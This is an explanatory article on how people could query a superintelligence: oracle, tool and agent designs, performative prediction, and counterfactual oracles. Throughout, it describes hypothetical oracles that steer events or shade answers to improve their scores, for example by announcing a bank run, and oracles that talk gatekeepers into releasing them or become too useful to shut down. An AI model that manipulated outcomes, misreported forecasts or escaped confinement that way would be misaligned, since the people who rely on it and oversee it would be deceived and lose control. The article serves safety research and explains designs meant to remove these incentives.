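# Oracles, tools, agents and self-modelling systems: how people could put questions to a superintelligence

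## Oracles, tools, agents and systems that model themselves

A superintelligence is a hypothetical computer system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual fields. If anyone built one, people would have to decide how to connect it to the rest of the world, and researchers have argued for well over a decade about which way would be safest. The system could be limited to answering questions, it could draw up plans for people to carry out, or it could plan and act by itself. These arrangements have names, some borrowed from folklore. The names are useful, but they combine design decisions that an engineer could make separately.

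The definition excludes systems that beat people at only one thing, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than the best human players. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The report uses the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of a median person. On either definition of superintelligence, the asker (the person or institution that puts the question and reads the answer) cannot count on being able to redo the system's work.

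An objective is the quantity that training or design makes a system's outputs score well on, such as games won for a chess program or closeness to the measured temperature for a weather model. An agent is a system that chooses its actions based on the effects it predicts they will have. A system can have an objective without being an agent. For example, engineers fit a weather model to past measurements, and it produces forecasts without taking the forecasts' effects into account.

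### Bostrom's four types

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle", and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* places it among four types. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions; on this definition even a pocket calculator is an oracle, a superhuman but very narrow one. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may be long-range. A tool is software that does not behave like an agent at all. In the version that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended in 2012, it computes and displays options, and a person decides whether to act on them. (Computer scientists also use "oracle" for an imaginary black box that solves a given problem in one step, as a reader's comment on Arbital's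 *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out. That meaning is unrelated.)

One request shows the difference. Suppose a hospital asks: find a treatment for this disease.

- An oracle would return a written answer, perhaps the formula of a compound and the probability that it stops the disease. It would then do nothing until the next question.
- A tool would display several candidate treatments, with the steps for making and testing each and the likely side effects. A doctor or a laboratory would choose one, or none, and do the work.
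- An integrated agent, which observes, plans and acts with no person between the plan and the act, would design the compound, order its synthesis, recruit patients and adjust the dose as results came in. The hospital would see each step as it happened, or afterwards.

Genies and sovereigns are both integrated agents. The difference between them is small, since a command like "keep this disease from spreading" could occupy a genie for decades. Bostrom also considers genies and sovereigns with a preview function, which describe what they are about to do before they do it. A genie that waits for approval after each preview is close to a tool.

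Each type could stand in for the others. A person could use an oracle as a genie by asking it what a genie should do next and carrying out every answer themselves. A genie ordered to write one answer and do nothing else is an oracle for as long as it obeys. Bostrom therefore holds that all the types could ultimately achieve the same things. They differ as approaches to the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence from acting against the interests of the people who built it.

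### Advisors, question-answerers and predictors

*Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, summarises a taxonomy of oracles that Luke Muehlhauser published in March 2012, working from an older draft by Daniel Dewey. Muehlhauser separated oracles that are agents with a goal of answering questions from those that have no goals and work like very powerful calculators. He then sorted the second group by what they compute.

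An advisor takes in data about the world and works out what people ought to do. A question-answerer takes in data and a question and returns the answer. A predictor takes in data and returns a probability distribution over future data. The hospital could ask an advisor whether to treat the patients at all, given the cost and suffering of treatment. It could ask a question-answerer which compound blocks a certain protein, and a predictor for the chance that next year's trial records will show an improvement.

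Muehlhauser held that building an advisor is as hard as building a safe agent, because computing what people ought to do requires a full account of what they value. Anyone who had such an account could build a trustworthy agent directly and would not need an oracle. The question-answerer has part of the same problem, because people can ask it what they ought to do, and many questions that seem purely factual also depend on values. For example, which treatment is best depends on whose standard is used to judge it.

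### Three choices that the labels mix

These classifications place oracles differently. Bostrom allows an oracle to be either a tool or an agent confined to answering questions. Arbital lists oracles as a subtype of genie, and Muehlhauser's scheme splits them into two groups. The classifications differ because the term "oracle" specifies only what a system outputs, not how it arrives at that output.

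Grace tried to organise the types along two scales: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how far people keep a say in what it does. The two partly substitute for each other, since a machine that people direct closely has less need to direct itself. She acknowledged that the types fit these scales poorly. Tools appeared in two places because a tool could also be autonomous, such as a program that continuously turns scientific papers into popular science books without supervision or any larger aim. Neither scale measures whether a system represents itself.

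It is clearer to ask three separate questions about a system: what can it output, what selects the output, and does it have a self-model (an internal representation of itself and of the effects of its outputs)? The answers can combine freely, as some familiar or easily imagined systems show.

| System | What it can output | What selects the output | Self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Digits on a display | Rules of arithmetic | No |
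| Simple automatic trading program | Orders to buy and sell | Rules its programmers wrote | No |
| Chat system tuned on users' ratings | Text | Ratings of earlier answers | Possibly |
| Forecaster that allows for the effect of publishing its forecasts | Probabilities | Accuracy | Yes |
| Robot that plans around its own reach and battery | Movements | Progress on a chore | Yes |

A commenter on Grace's guide offered automated trading systems as present-day examples of sovereigns. That is fair if we classify systems by their output, since trading systems act in the world without anyone approving each trade. But a trading program that follows fixed rules is closer to a calculator in how it selects its output.

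Changing one feature of a single system at a time shows the same independence. For example, a program might answer medical questions in text, be trained to match the results in trial records, and contain no representation of itself. If its designers connect it to a pharmacy's ordering system, so that naming a drug dispatches it, they change the program's output but not its training or its lack of a self-model. If they instead keep the text output but retrain the program on how satisfied patients say they are, a comforting answer can score higher than a correct one. Or they could leave the output and training objective alone and give the program information about itself, including what data it learned from, who reads its answers, and what those readers tend to do next. The program could then take its own influence into account when working out an answer, which might improve the answer but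 might also distort it.

A reflective system has a self-model and uses it in its reasoning. Oracles, tools and agents can each be reflective or not, so "reflective" is not a fourth alternative to them.

Choosing one of these features may also produce another that nobody planned. For example, a system that learns from enough data about the world may form a representation of itself, because that world includes the computers that run it and the people who read its answers.

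### What selects an answer

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued against an assumption often behind proposals for oracles, that a system which only answers questions would not need goals. Almost none of the strings of text a machine could print are the right answer to a hard question, so some process has to pick out the right one, and that process also has to decide what to study and compute along the way. He argued that people overlook this because they can't see their own mental machinery. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not feel that they are pursuing an aim, though a great deal of purposeful machinery produced the reply.

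Yudkowsky concluded that every oracle will be agent-like. *Oracle AI* explains the worry that an oracle might try to convert everything outside its box into computers, because more computing power helps in forming correct beliefs. It is hard to dispute that something must select the oracle's answer. But the conclusion follows only if the selection ranges over actions in the world, such as acquiring hardware, as well as over candidate answers. A calculator reliably picks the one correct answer out of many possible ones and shows no tendency to acquire anything. The general argument about selection does not settle whether a system could give superintelligent answers and still resemble the calculator in this respect.

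For a system that gives probabilities, there is a standard way to say what should do the selecting. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts that gives the best expected score to the forecaster's true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the event. The simplest example is the squared error. Let the outcome count as 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and let the forecaster report a number r. The loss is the square of the difference between r and the outcome, and lower is better. If the true chance of recovery is p, the expected loss is

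p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster can reduce only (r − p)², and does best by setting r equal to p. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9, which sounds more helpful, gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the loss were the distance between report and outcome, without squaring. For an event with a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 would give an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 would give only 0.30. A system trained this way would learn to exaggerate, and its designers might never notice that they were rewarding exaggeration.

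The calculation assumes that p stays the same whatever the forecaster says. That assumption is safe if the forecast is kept secret, but much less safe if a system that everybody trusts publishes it.

### Why the oracle appealed, and why it stayed hard

The longest early study of the idea, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), came from Oxford. It concluded that an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

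Stuart Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the clearest account of why oracles are attractive. Armstrong imagines libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists each building an autonomous AI that they consider safe. Each group would have to put its own values into the machine, and each would reject the others' results. But they would all describe a safe oracle the same way, as a system that stays confined and answers accurately. Because human values take much longer to describe than accuracy, Armstrong judged the safe oracle to be the easier target, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, though he advised against taking the estimate literally.

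The groups agree only on what the machine should be, and they would stop agreeing as soon as they had to decide what to ask it. Bostrom also points out that an oracle that works as intended can still be misused. Muehlhauser directly disagreed with Armstrong, holding that an oracle with goals of its own is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones, which makes the safety problem no easier. Both positions are defensible because they concern different machines. If the system selects its answers for their effects on the world, the whole of human values matters again and Muehlhauser is right. Armstrong's shorter description is enough only if the system selects answers for accuracy alone and can be accurate without steering anyone.

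The Oxford group was cautious even about a system that can only print text, most obviously because it could persuade people to let it out. Armstrong cites informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI over a text channel and other people played the gatekeeper, with a $10 reward for refusing to release him. He persuaded them to do so in three of five games. Five games between volunteers are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a person can sometimes talk his way out through text alone, and a superintelligence would presumably argue better. It could also supply a design with a hidden flaw, or become so useful that nobody would dare to switch it off. Physical confinement can block other means of escape, but it doesn't make the system's answers safe to read.

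The obvious ways of instilling good behaviour also looked unreliable. People can train a system by rewarding the answers they like, and it may learn ideas that no one could have written down as rules. But because the rewards come from people, the system also gets practice in working out what makes people give them, a skill we would not want an oracle to have.

Explicit rules raise a different problem. A rule such as "stay confined" must define whether it covers only the program itself or also exact copies, copies with small changes, and other programs that behave the same way. To follow the rule, the system would also have to represent its own location and the consequences of its actions, so a rule meant to keep an oracle harmless requires the oracle to model itself.

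Armstrong called the survey of control methods a "generally discouraging exercise", but he still recommended steering research on very capable AI towards oracles. He thought keeping a system confined and accurate was a strictly simpler problem than making a general AI safe. Confinement also makes more methods of control available. He blamed the poor state of control methods on how little anyone had studied them, and expected modest effort to bring a good deal of progress.

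### One model in two roles

No system in use in October 2026 is a superintelligence on the definitions above. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI. The choice between oracle and agent already applies to these models, however. Developers sell the same language model as a question-answerer in a chat window and as an agent inside a program that lets it run code, search the web and change files. The recent AI runs that Genewein and colleagues list include both kinds of work. One produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch for people to check. Another moved a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

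A hospital could therefore ask a model for candidate compounds and get back a paragraph, then give the same model access to a laboratory's ordering system and have it place the orders. Only the output channel has changed, and a customer can widen that channel with a few lines of code. The process that selects the outputs comes from the model's training and is the same in both uses.

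## How an answer can change the event it predicts

An oracle that can only print text still affects the world through the people who read it. If depositors trust it and it announces that their bank will probably fail, many will withdraw their money, and the bank may fail for that reason alone. Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty when a prediction can change its own outcome, as it can for many of the questions people would most want to ask a widely trusted oracle.

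### The reaction function

Let p be the probability that the oracle announces, and let the reaction function f(p) be the probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. If nobody reads the answer, f is constant, because the event is equally likely whatever the oracle announces. An answer is self-consistent if it is still correct after it is announced, so that f(p) = p. Such a value of p is called a fixed point of f.

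Suppose the oracle announces a 40% chance that a certain bank will fail. A few nervous customers leave, and the chance of failure is in fact 40%. If the oracle had announced 95%, there would have been a run on the bank, and the chance would have been 95%. Both answers are accurate. The expected squared loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Announced chance of failure | Chance after the announcement | Expected squared loss |
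|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 97% | 0.03 |

The first term is the error in the announcement. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which this oracle, unlike an ordinary forecaster, can change. The error is zero at both 40% and 95%, so the losses differ only because a bank in the middle of a run is easier to predict than a shaky one. An oracle that picks the answer with the lowest expected loss will therefore announce 95% rather than 40%, and cause the run.

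It would achieve an even lower loss by announcing 100%. That overstates the danger by three percentage points, which adds 0.0009 to the loss, but the extra panic cuts the second term from 0.0475 to 0.0291. So the best-scoring answer in this example is harmful and slightly false.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a question with three self-consistent answers. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. An answer of 10% would discourage everyone enough to make it correct, while 90% would bring in enough money and effort to make that correct instead. An answer of 80% is also self-consistent, but only precariously. The question doesn't determine which of the three the oracle should report, and its choice will partly decide the company's future.

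Heitzig worries that when several answers are valid, a capable system could learn to choose the one that leads to outcomes that improve its score. Heitzig does not object to an answer influencing events, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn. Nobody objects when a doctor predicts an illness early enough to prevent it, though that prediction also changes the event.

### An old problem in economics

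Social scientists argued about how predictions change events long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the debate to the 1928 thesis of the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, in which a false belief causes the events that make it true, and called it the self-fulfilling prophecy. His main example was a run on a bank.

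In 1954 Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern in a paper on election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did so in a more general one. They all used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to show that a correct public prediction can exist even when people react to it. For a single probability, a graph of f(p) against p, with both axes running from 0 to 1, shows why. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so if it has no jumps it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and there f(p) = p.

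Without the condition about jumps, there may be no correct answer. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which makes the actual chance 20%, and otherwise use it as usual, which makes the actual chance 80%. Any forecast the oracle announced would then be wrong. Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that at least one self-consistent answer exists, and doesn't determine how many there are or which of them would be good for anyone.

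In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning as performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the probability of the event it is about. They distinguished two possible goals for a learner. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best prediction for the world it produces. For a probability forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes the true belief the only best report), this means the forecast is self-consistent. A prediction is performatively optimal if no other prediction would score better once the effects of each are counted. In the bank example, 40% and 95% are both stable, but 100% scores better than either.

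Stability is a weak guarantee, because a stable prediction can still be uninformative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives simple examples in which predictions match the resulting outcomes exactly but explain none of the variation between cases. Predictors also differ in how much they influence outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this literature, describes a measure of this influence called performative power and observes that firms with a lot of it can steer populations towards outcomes that are more profitable for them. An oracle that everybody consulted would presumably have a lot of performative power.

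### What scoring rules reward when forecasts have effects

A better scoring rule may not fix this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modelled yes-or-no forecasts that influence the event and found that strictly proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proved a general impossibility result for the classical rules that holds even when the question is set up to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. They note that most of the theory assumes that forecasts have no effect, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in a 1956 paper.

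Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed results in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a report as honest if it is self-consistent, and ask when the best-scoring report is honest. They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions with exactly one self-consistent report where some other report scores better. This happens even when a change in the report moves the true probability by a smaller amount.

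For squared error, the expected loss is p² + f(p)(1 − 2p). At a self-consistent answer, its slope is f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the amount by which the true chance moves when the announced chance moves slightly. The slope is zero only if f′(p) is zero or the answer is exactly 50%. At any other self-consistent answer between 0 and 1, the oracle can lower its expected loss by slightly raising or lowering the number it announces.

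Suppose an event's only self-consistent answer is 30%, and its true chance moves by half a percentage point for every point the announced chance moves. Announcing 30% gives an expected loss of 0.21. Announcing 0% brings the true chance down to 15% and the expected loss down to 0.15, the lowest possible. An oracle that minimises expected loss would therefore report that the event is impossible, even though it would happen about one time in seven. Weaker influence makes the distortion smaller but doesn't remove it. If the true chance moved by only a fifth of a point for every point, the best-scoring announcement would be about 23%, with a true chance of about 29%.

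In these examples the oracle gains by pushing the event's probability further from 50%. The same is true of warnings that people act on, but the distortion is in the opposite direction. If alarm makes a disaster less likely, an oracle can improve its score by overstating a small risk, because people's precautions make the disaster rarer and therefore easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases are typical. Under mild conditions, a smooth reaction function drawn at random has zero probability of making a self-consistent answer strictly between 0 and 1 the best-scoring one. They also show that, for a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the gap between the announced and the true chance is at most the steepest slope of the reaction function f multiplied by the announcement's distance from 50%. An oracle with little influence on an event therefore can't gain by being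 far wrong about it.

For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring answer as close to honesty as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on how steep the reaction function f can be. But these rules have to penalise errors near some probabilities vastly more than equal errors near others, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the designer demands more accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that a model trained this way might forecast well near a probability of two thirds but badly near one half. Where several answers are self-consistent, the rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest. The researchers also prove that with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for every reaction function of a given steepness.

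They also simulated 1,000 randomly generated linear reaction functions with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the simulations finished. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting true probabilities, each a list of five numbers, averaged 0.10. Forecasts have a large effect in these toy worlds, so the figure is weak evidence of how wrong a real oracle would be.

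### Whether training would instil the incentive

The mathematics above describes an oracle that already picks its answers by expected score, taking into account how each answer affects the event. It doesn't show that training would produce such an oracle. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates the existence of an incentive from a learner's response to it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. A learner that behaves that way pursues the incentive.

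In the simplest experiment, a program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The right prediction for both is zero. However, if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes later error, so it lowers the total expected error whenever the variance it removes is larger than 0.25.

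Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the latest examples, learned to predict zero and did not use the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, many learners failed the test. The measure of performance had not changed, but the selection step compared learners after their predictions had taken effect, so it favoured those that had made their later predictions easier.

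A simulation of news recommenders gave a similar result. Recommenders changed their users' interests earlier, faster and further under population-based training than under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they would arise in a real service. But it shows that changing the training method can reveal an incentive that was already present.

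If a developer trains the oracle in the bank example by gradient descent on past events, its forecasts in training can't affect the outcomes, because every bank in the data has already failed or survived. Training therefore doesn't reward steering. The developer might then update the oracle on events that follow its own published answers, still treating each outcome as a given fact. If the oracle has settled on 40% and similar banks fail 40% of the time, the average correction is zero, so training doesn't pull the forecast towards 95%.

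Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated updating of this kind leads to self-consistent answers under suitable conditions, and that the starting point determines which one. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and the self-consistent answers are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the AI first announces 50%, the true chance is 47.6%. If it then announces 47.6%, the true chance falls again, and repeated corrections bring the forecast down to 10%. If it had started at 70%, the same process would have raised the forecast to 90%. The process never compares the two end points' scores, but it may still end in a bank run.

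Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes whole answers more likely if they earned a high reward, whatever the reason. If an oracle in training sometimes announced 95%, and real depositors reacted, those announcements would score better on average than announcements of 40%, and training would reinforce them. Developers have started to use real events as a source of reward, as in FutureWorld, a 2026 training environment for predictive agents cited in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). As long as nobody acts on the practice forecasts, the reaction function is flat and there is no steering to reinforce. That would change if a developer trained on forecasts that a large public was already following.

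*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways the behaviour could arise without being directly trained. A model might search over possible answers and compare their expected scores, either by design or because it learned to. Selection outside gradient descent could also favour the behaviour, as in population-based training or when companies compete to sell the predictor with the best record. A model trained only on past events might generalise to the behaviour once it is in use and can tell that its answers affect events. In Hudson's toy experiments, some models learned to manipulate, and a different training objective that removes the incentive could undo this.

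The generalisation route is the hardest to assess. It is the main subject of *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay by Rubi and Johannes, which considers an oracle trained on historical data. The oracle could learn to report its estimated probabilities honestly, or to report whatever maximises its expected score. These policies give identical answers in training, where no answer affects an outcome, so training on that data does not favour either one. They differ only in use, when an answer can affect the outcome. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance would make 80% correct, and announcing 30% would make 30% correct. The score-maximiser chooses 80%, because an event with an 80% chance is easier to predict than one with a 30% chance. The honest policy allows either answer, so something other than honesty has to determine which one the oracle gives.

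Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the honest policy. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser then needs an extra calculation that never improves its results in training, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. The argument is plausible but has little experimental support. Nobody appears to have published a direct test on language models in 2025 or 2026. Such a test would have to train a model on forecasts that its readers act on, then check whether it favours answers that make events easier to predict.

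### Whether a system would look for such answers

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company that builds a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that if everyone uses the machine, its answers will shape events. Stocks, for example, will rise or fall because it predicted they would. Often, any of several different predictions would come true if the machine gave it, so something has to determine which one it gives. The intern concludes that the machine needs to learn human values so that it can pick the prediction with the best consequences. Muehlhauser saw the same difficulty in building an advisor.

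An engineer in the story thinks the machine doesn't work that way. According to the engineer, the machine's calculations don't treat its answer as separate from the event it predicts, so it never compares what would happen if it gave different answers. The two descriptions differ about how the machine works inside, and an accuracy score is compatible with both.

*Predictors as Agents*, an essay from the same circle, argues for the intern's side. A powerful predictor will learn that its predictions are part of the environment it is predicting. Researchers might ask it how a hiring decision will turn out, then decide according to its answer. To be accurate, the predictor must find an answer that comes true once people have heard it, and the essay expects that a sufficiently powerful model can find one. That seems right for a predictor that represents its own influence. However, the need for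 accuracy explains only why the predictor would find a self-consistent answer, not why it would rank all such answers and choose the one with the lowest loss.

A predictor can also arrive at self-fulfilling answers without knowing anything about itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, part of the discussion that followed Demski's story, describes several ways this could happen. Operators might repeat a question until the answers stop changing, with the machine each time taking into account how people reacted to its last answer. Two machines that are each given the other's predictions could also arrive at self-fulfilling answers together.

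A belief about accuracy can also lead to a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a machine has learned that a certain predictor is almost always right, and that an important person is about to consult it. The machine works out the future by drafting a story and revising whatever looks implausible. A draft in which the trusted predictor is wrong looks implausible, so the machine changes the prediction. The person in the story then acts differently, so the machine has to revise the story again. The revisions tend to stop at a prediction that brings itself about. The essay's author conceded to a reader that this isn't certain to happen, since a revision that fixes one part of the story can spoil another.

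A self-fulfilling answer could come from repeated updating or an ordinary search for a coherent story, so it would not prove that the oracle had been steering the outcome. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-aware if it takes the effects of its prediction into account when choosing it, and consequence-blind if it does not. They regard consequence-blindness as the ideal but think it unlikely to arise by default. Work on training a predictor with no stake in the outcome starts from this problem.

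The harm a steering oracle could do depends on what people are willing to go along with. Rubi and Johannes suggest that self-fulfilling answers will tend to look good to the people who receive them, because people who hear that their plan will end badly usually drop it. They acknowledge that a falling stock market is an exception. A bank run is a similar one, because each depositor does better by withdrawing early, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. Hudson raises a more extreme possibility, that a very capable system would prefer a world without living people because dead people are easier to predict. That would require an oracle with enormous influence whose score rewarded predictability in general, which is much more than the bank example assumes.

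### Influencing the next question

An oracle could also improve its record by changing what people ask it. Suppose the true chance of some event is 50% and nothing the oracle says can alter it. Reporting 80% adds 0.09 to the expected loss. Suppose also that the false answer leads the asker to replace two later questions about 50% chances with two about 95% chances. The expected loss from an honest answer to each then falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, a total reduction of 0.405. An oracle that minimised its loss over the whole series would give the false answer.

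An oracle's incentives depend on how its score adds up over time. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle maximising total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimising total inaccuracy would do best if people stopped asking. If the oracle were also scored on how its past forecasts turned out, and had said on Monday that a bank would fail, it could shade Wednesday's answer about the safety of deposits to help Monday's forecast come true.

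None of this arises if the oracle is myopic, meaning it chooses each answer only for its score on that question. A myopic oracle could still announce 95% for the bank, because that effect is confined to a single question. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that ordinary training produces myopia by default, but they know of no way to guarantee it. They add that a myopic oracle might still coordinate with its past and future answers if it reasoned that the same procedure produces them all, and so treated its present choice as evidence about the others.

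An experiment by Krueger and colleagues suggests that scoring each answer separately is not always enough. An agent repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The designers rewarded the agent only for the current round, so a myopic agent should have betrayed every time. Some learning methods, including population-based training and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, sometimes produced agents that cooperated, giving up reward in the current round to gain more in a later one.

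## Oracle designs that remove the incentive to steer

An oracle gains from steering only when people read its answer, act on it, and so change the outcome that determines its score. Four designs interrupt this process at different points. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads. A low-bandwidth oracle must pick from a short list of answers, so it has few ways to influence anyone. A rule fixes the range that a set-valued oracle reports, so the oracle can't choose between self-consistent answers. Under joint scoring, several predictors compete, and a more predictable outcome gives none of them an advantage.

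### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume the worst about the oracle. They suppose that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could print would lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would then print that message whatever the question was. Armstrong and O'Rourke reason that a design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe for weaker systems.

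A counterfactual oracle gives an answer, which a random device hides from everyone with some small probability. If this erasure happens, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the facts, and rewards the oracle based on how the two compare. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

Let F be the quantity that the question is about, such as a company's profit next year, and let S(F, o) be a proper scoring rule. The reward is I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. If S is minus the squared error, the expected reward is

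−P(E) × [(o − E(F|E))² + Var(F|E)].

Here P(E) is the probability of an erasure, and E(F|E) and Var(F|E) are the expected value and variance of F given an erasure. Nobody reads o in an erasure, so neither E(F|E) nor Var(F|E) depends on it, and the oracle has nothing to gain from a bank run. It can reduce only the first term, which is zero when o = E(F|E). Its best answer is therefore an honest forecast of F for a world in which nobody reads the forecast. The message that would release the oracle gains it nothing, because by the time anyone reads an answer, the oracle has already received its reward of zero and shut down.

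The derivation assumes the oracle can't affect whether its answer is erased. With squared error, an erased answer earns zero at best and usually less, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would gain by doing so.

The design doesn't limit the length of the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke let several questions share one erasure and add up the scores. The asker can also request the most likely of several outcomes and its probability, but this needs the right scoring rule. Suppose three candidates in an election have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the oracle names one of them and is scored by squared error on the probability it states, its expected loss is 0.25 for naming the favourite and 0.16 for naming the outsider, so it would name the outsider. Armstrong and O'Rourke use rules that give higher expected scores for more likely outcomes. In one such rule, where o is the stated probability,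 the score is 2o − o² if the named candidate wins and −o² otherwise. An honest probability then scores 0.25 on average for the favourite and 0.04 for the outsider.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction is erased before anyone sees it, the profits run from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people see it, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erased predictions.

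One of the companies would earn 6 if the oracle announced nothing. Announcing 6 raises its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Other announcements have these effects:

| Announced profit | Profit after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x. The counterfactual oracle announces 6.

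During training, the network's average squared error on erased predictions fell to zero. Its error on the predictions that people read did not, because even a perfectly trained network would get these wrong by 30% of each company's undisturbed profit. If people asked about all the companies equally often, that network's average squared error on the predictions they read would be about 19.

How much this matters depends on what the asker wants to know. An investor who wants to know the actual profit has to correct the 6 to 7.8, which requires knowing how the market reacts. If the investor publishes the correction, the profit moves again, to 8.88. For warnings, people often want to know what would happen without the forecast. In the earlier bridge example, a counterfactual oracle would announce the 80% chance of a jam that holds when drivers hear nothing. The chance would then fall to 20%,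 making the forecast wrong because drivers had acted on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the same point about risks in general, that people who ask about them want self-defeating predictions. The bridge question has no self-consistent answer, so a counterfactual oracle can help where an oracle restricted to self-consistent numbers could not.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

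A causal influence diagram uses squares for a system's decisions, diamonds for its scores, and arrows for causal influence. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use these diagrams to work out which variables a system could have an incentive to observe and which to control. A system can gain by influencing something only if arrows lead from its decision to that thing, and from there to its score.

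In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw oracles as diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. In ordinary supervised learning, the answer and the correct label both have arrows to the score, but no arrow runs from the answer to the label. If people act on the answer before the label exists, as with a published stock forecast, the diagram gains that arrow, and the system can raise its score by using its answer to steer events. For the counterfactual oracle, they draw the world twice. The answer affects events in the actual world, but the score depends on events in the other copy, where nobody reads the answer, so no path leads from the answer through actual events to the score.

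The diagram makes the argument easy to check, but the argument depends on the diagram having the right arrows. If the oracle could tamper with the scoring machine, or if news of its answer leaked out, the diagram would need arrows for those effects too. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the system already acts to maximise its score within the arrangement shown. They write that a system trained by supervised learning will keep acting, once in use, as if its answers had no effect. Rubi and Johannes's analysis of historical training showed that the training could generalise in this way, but also in others.

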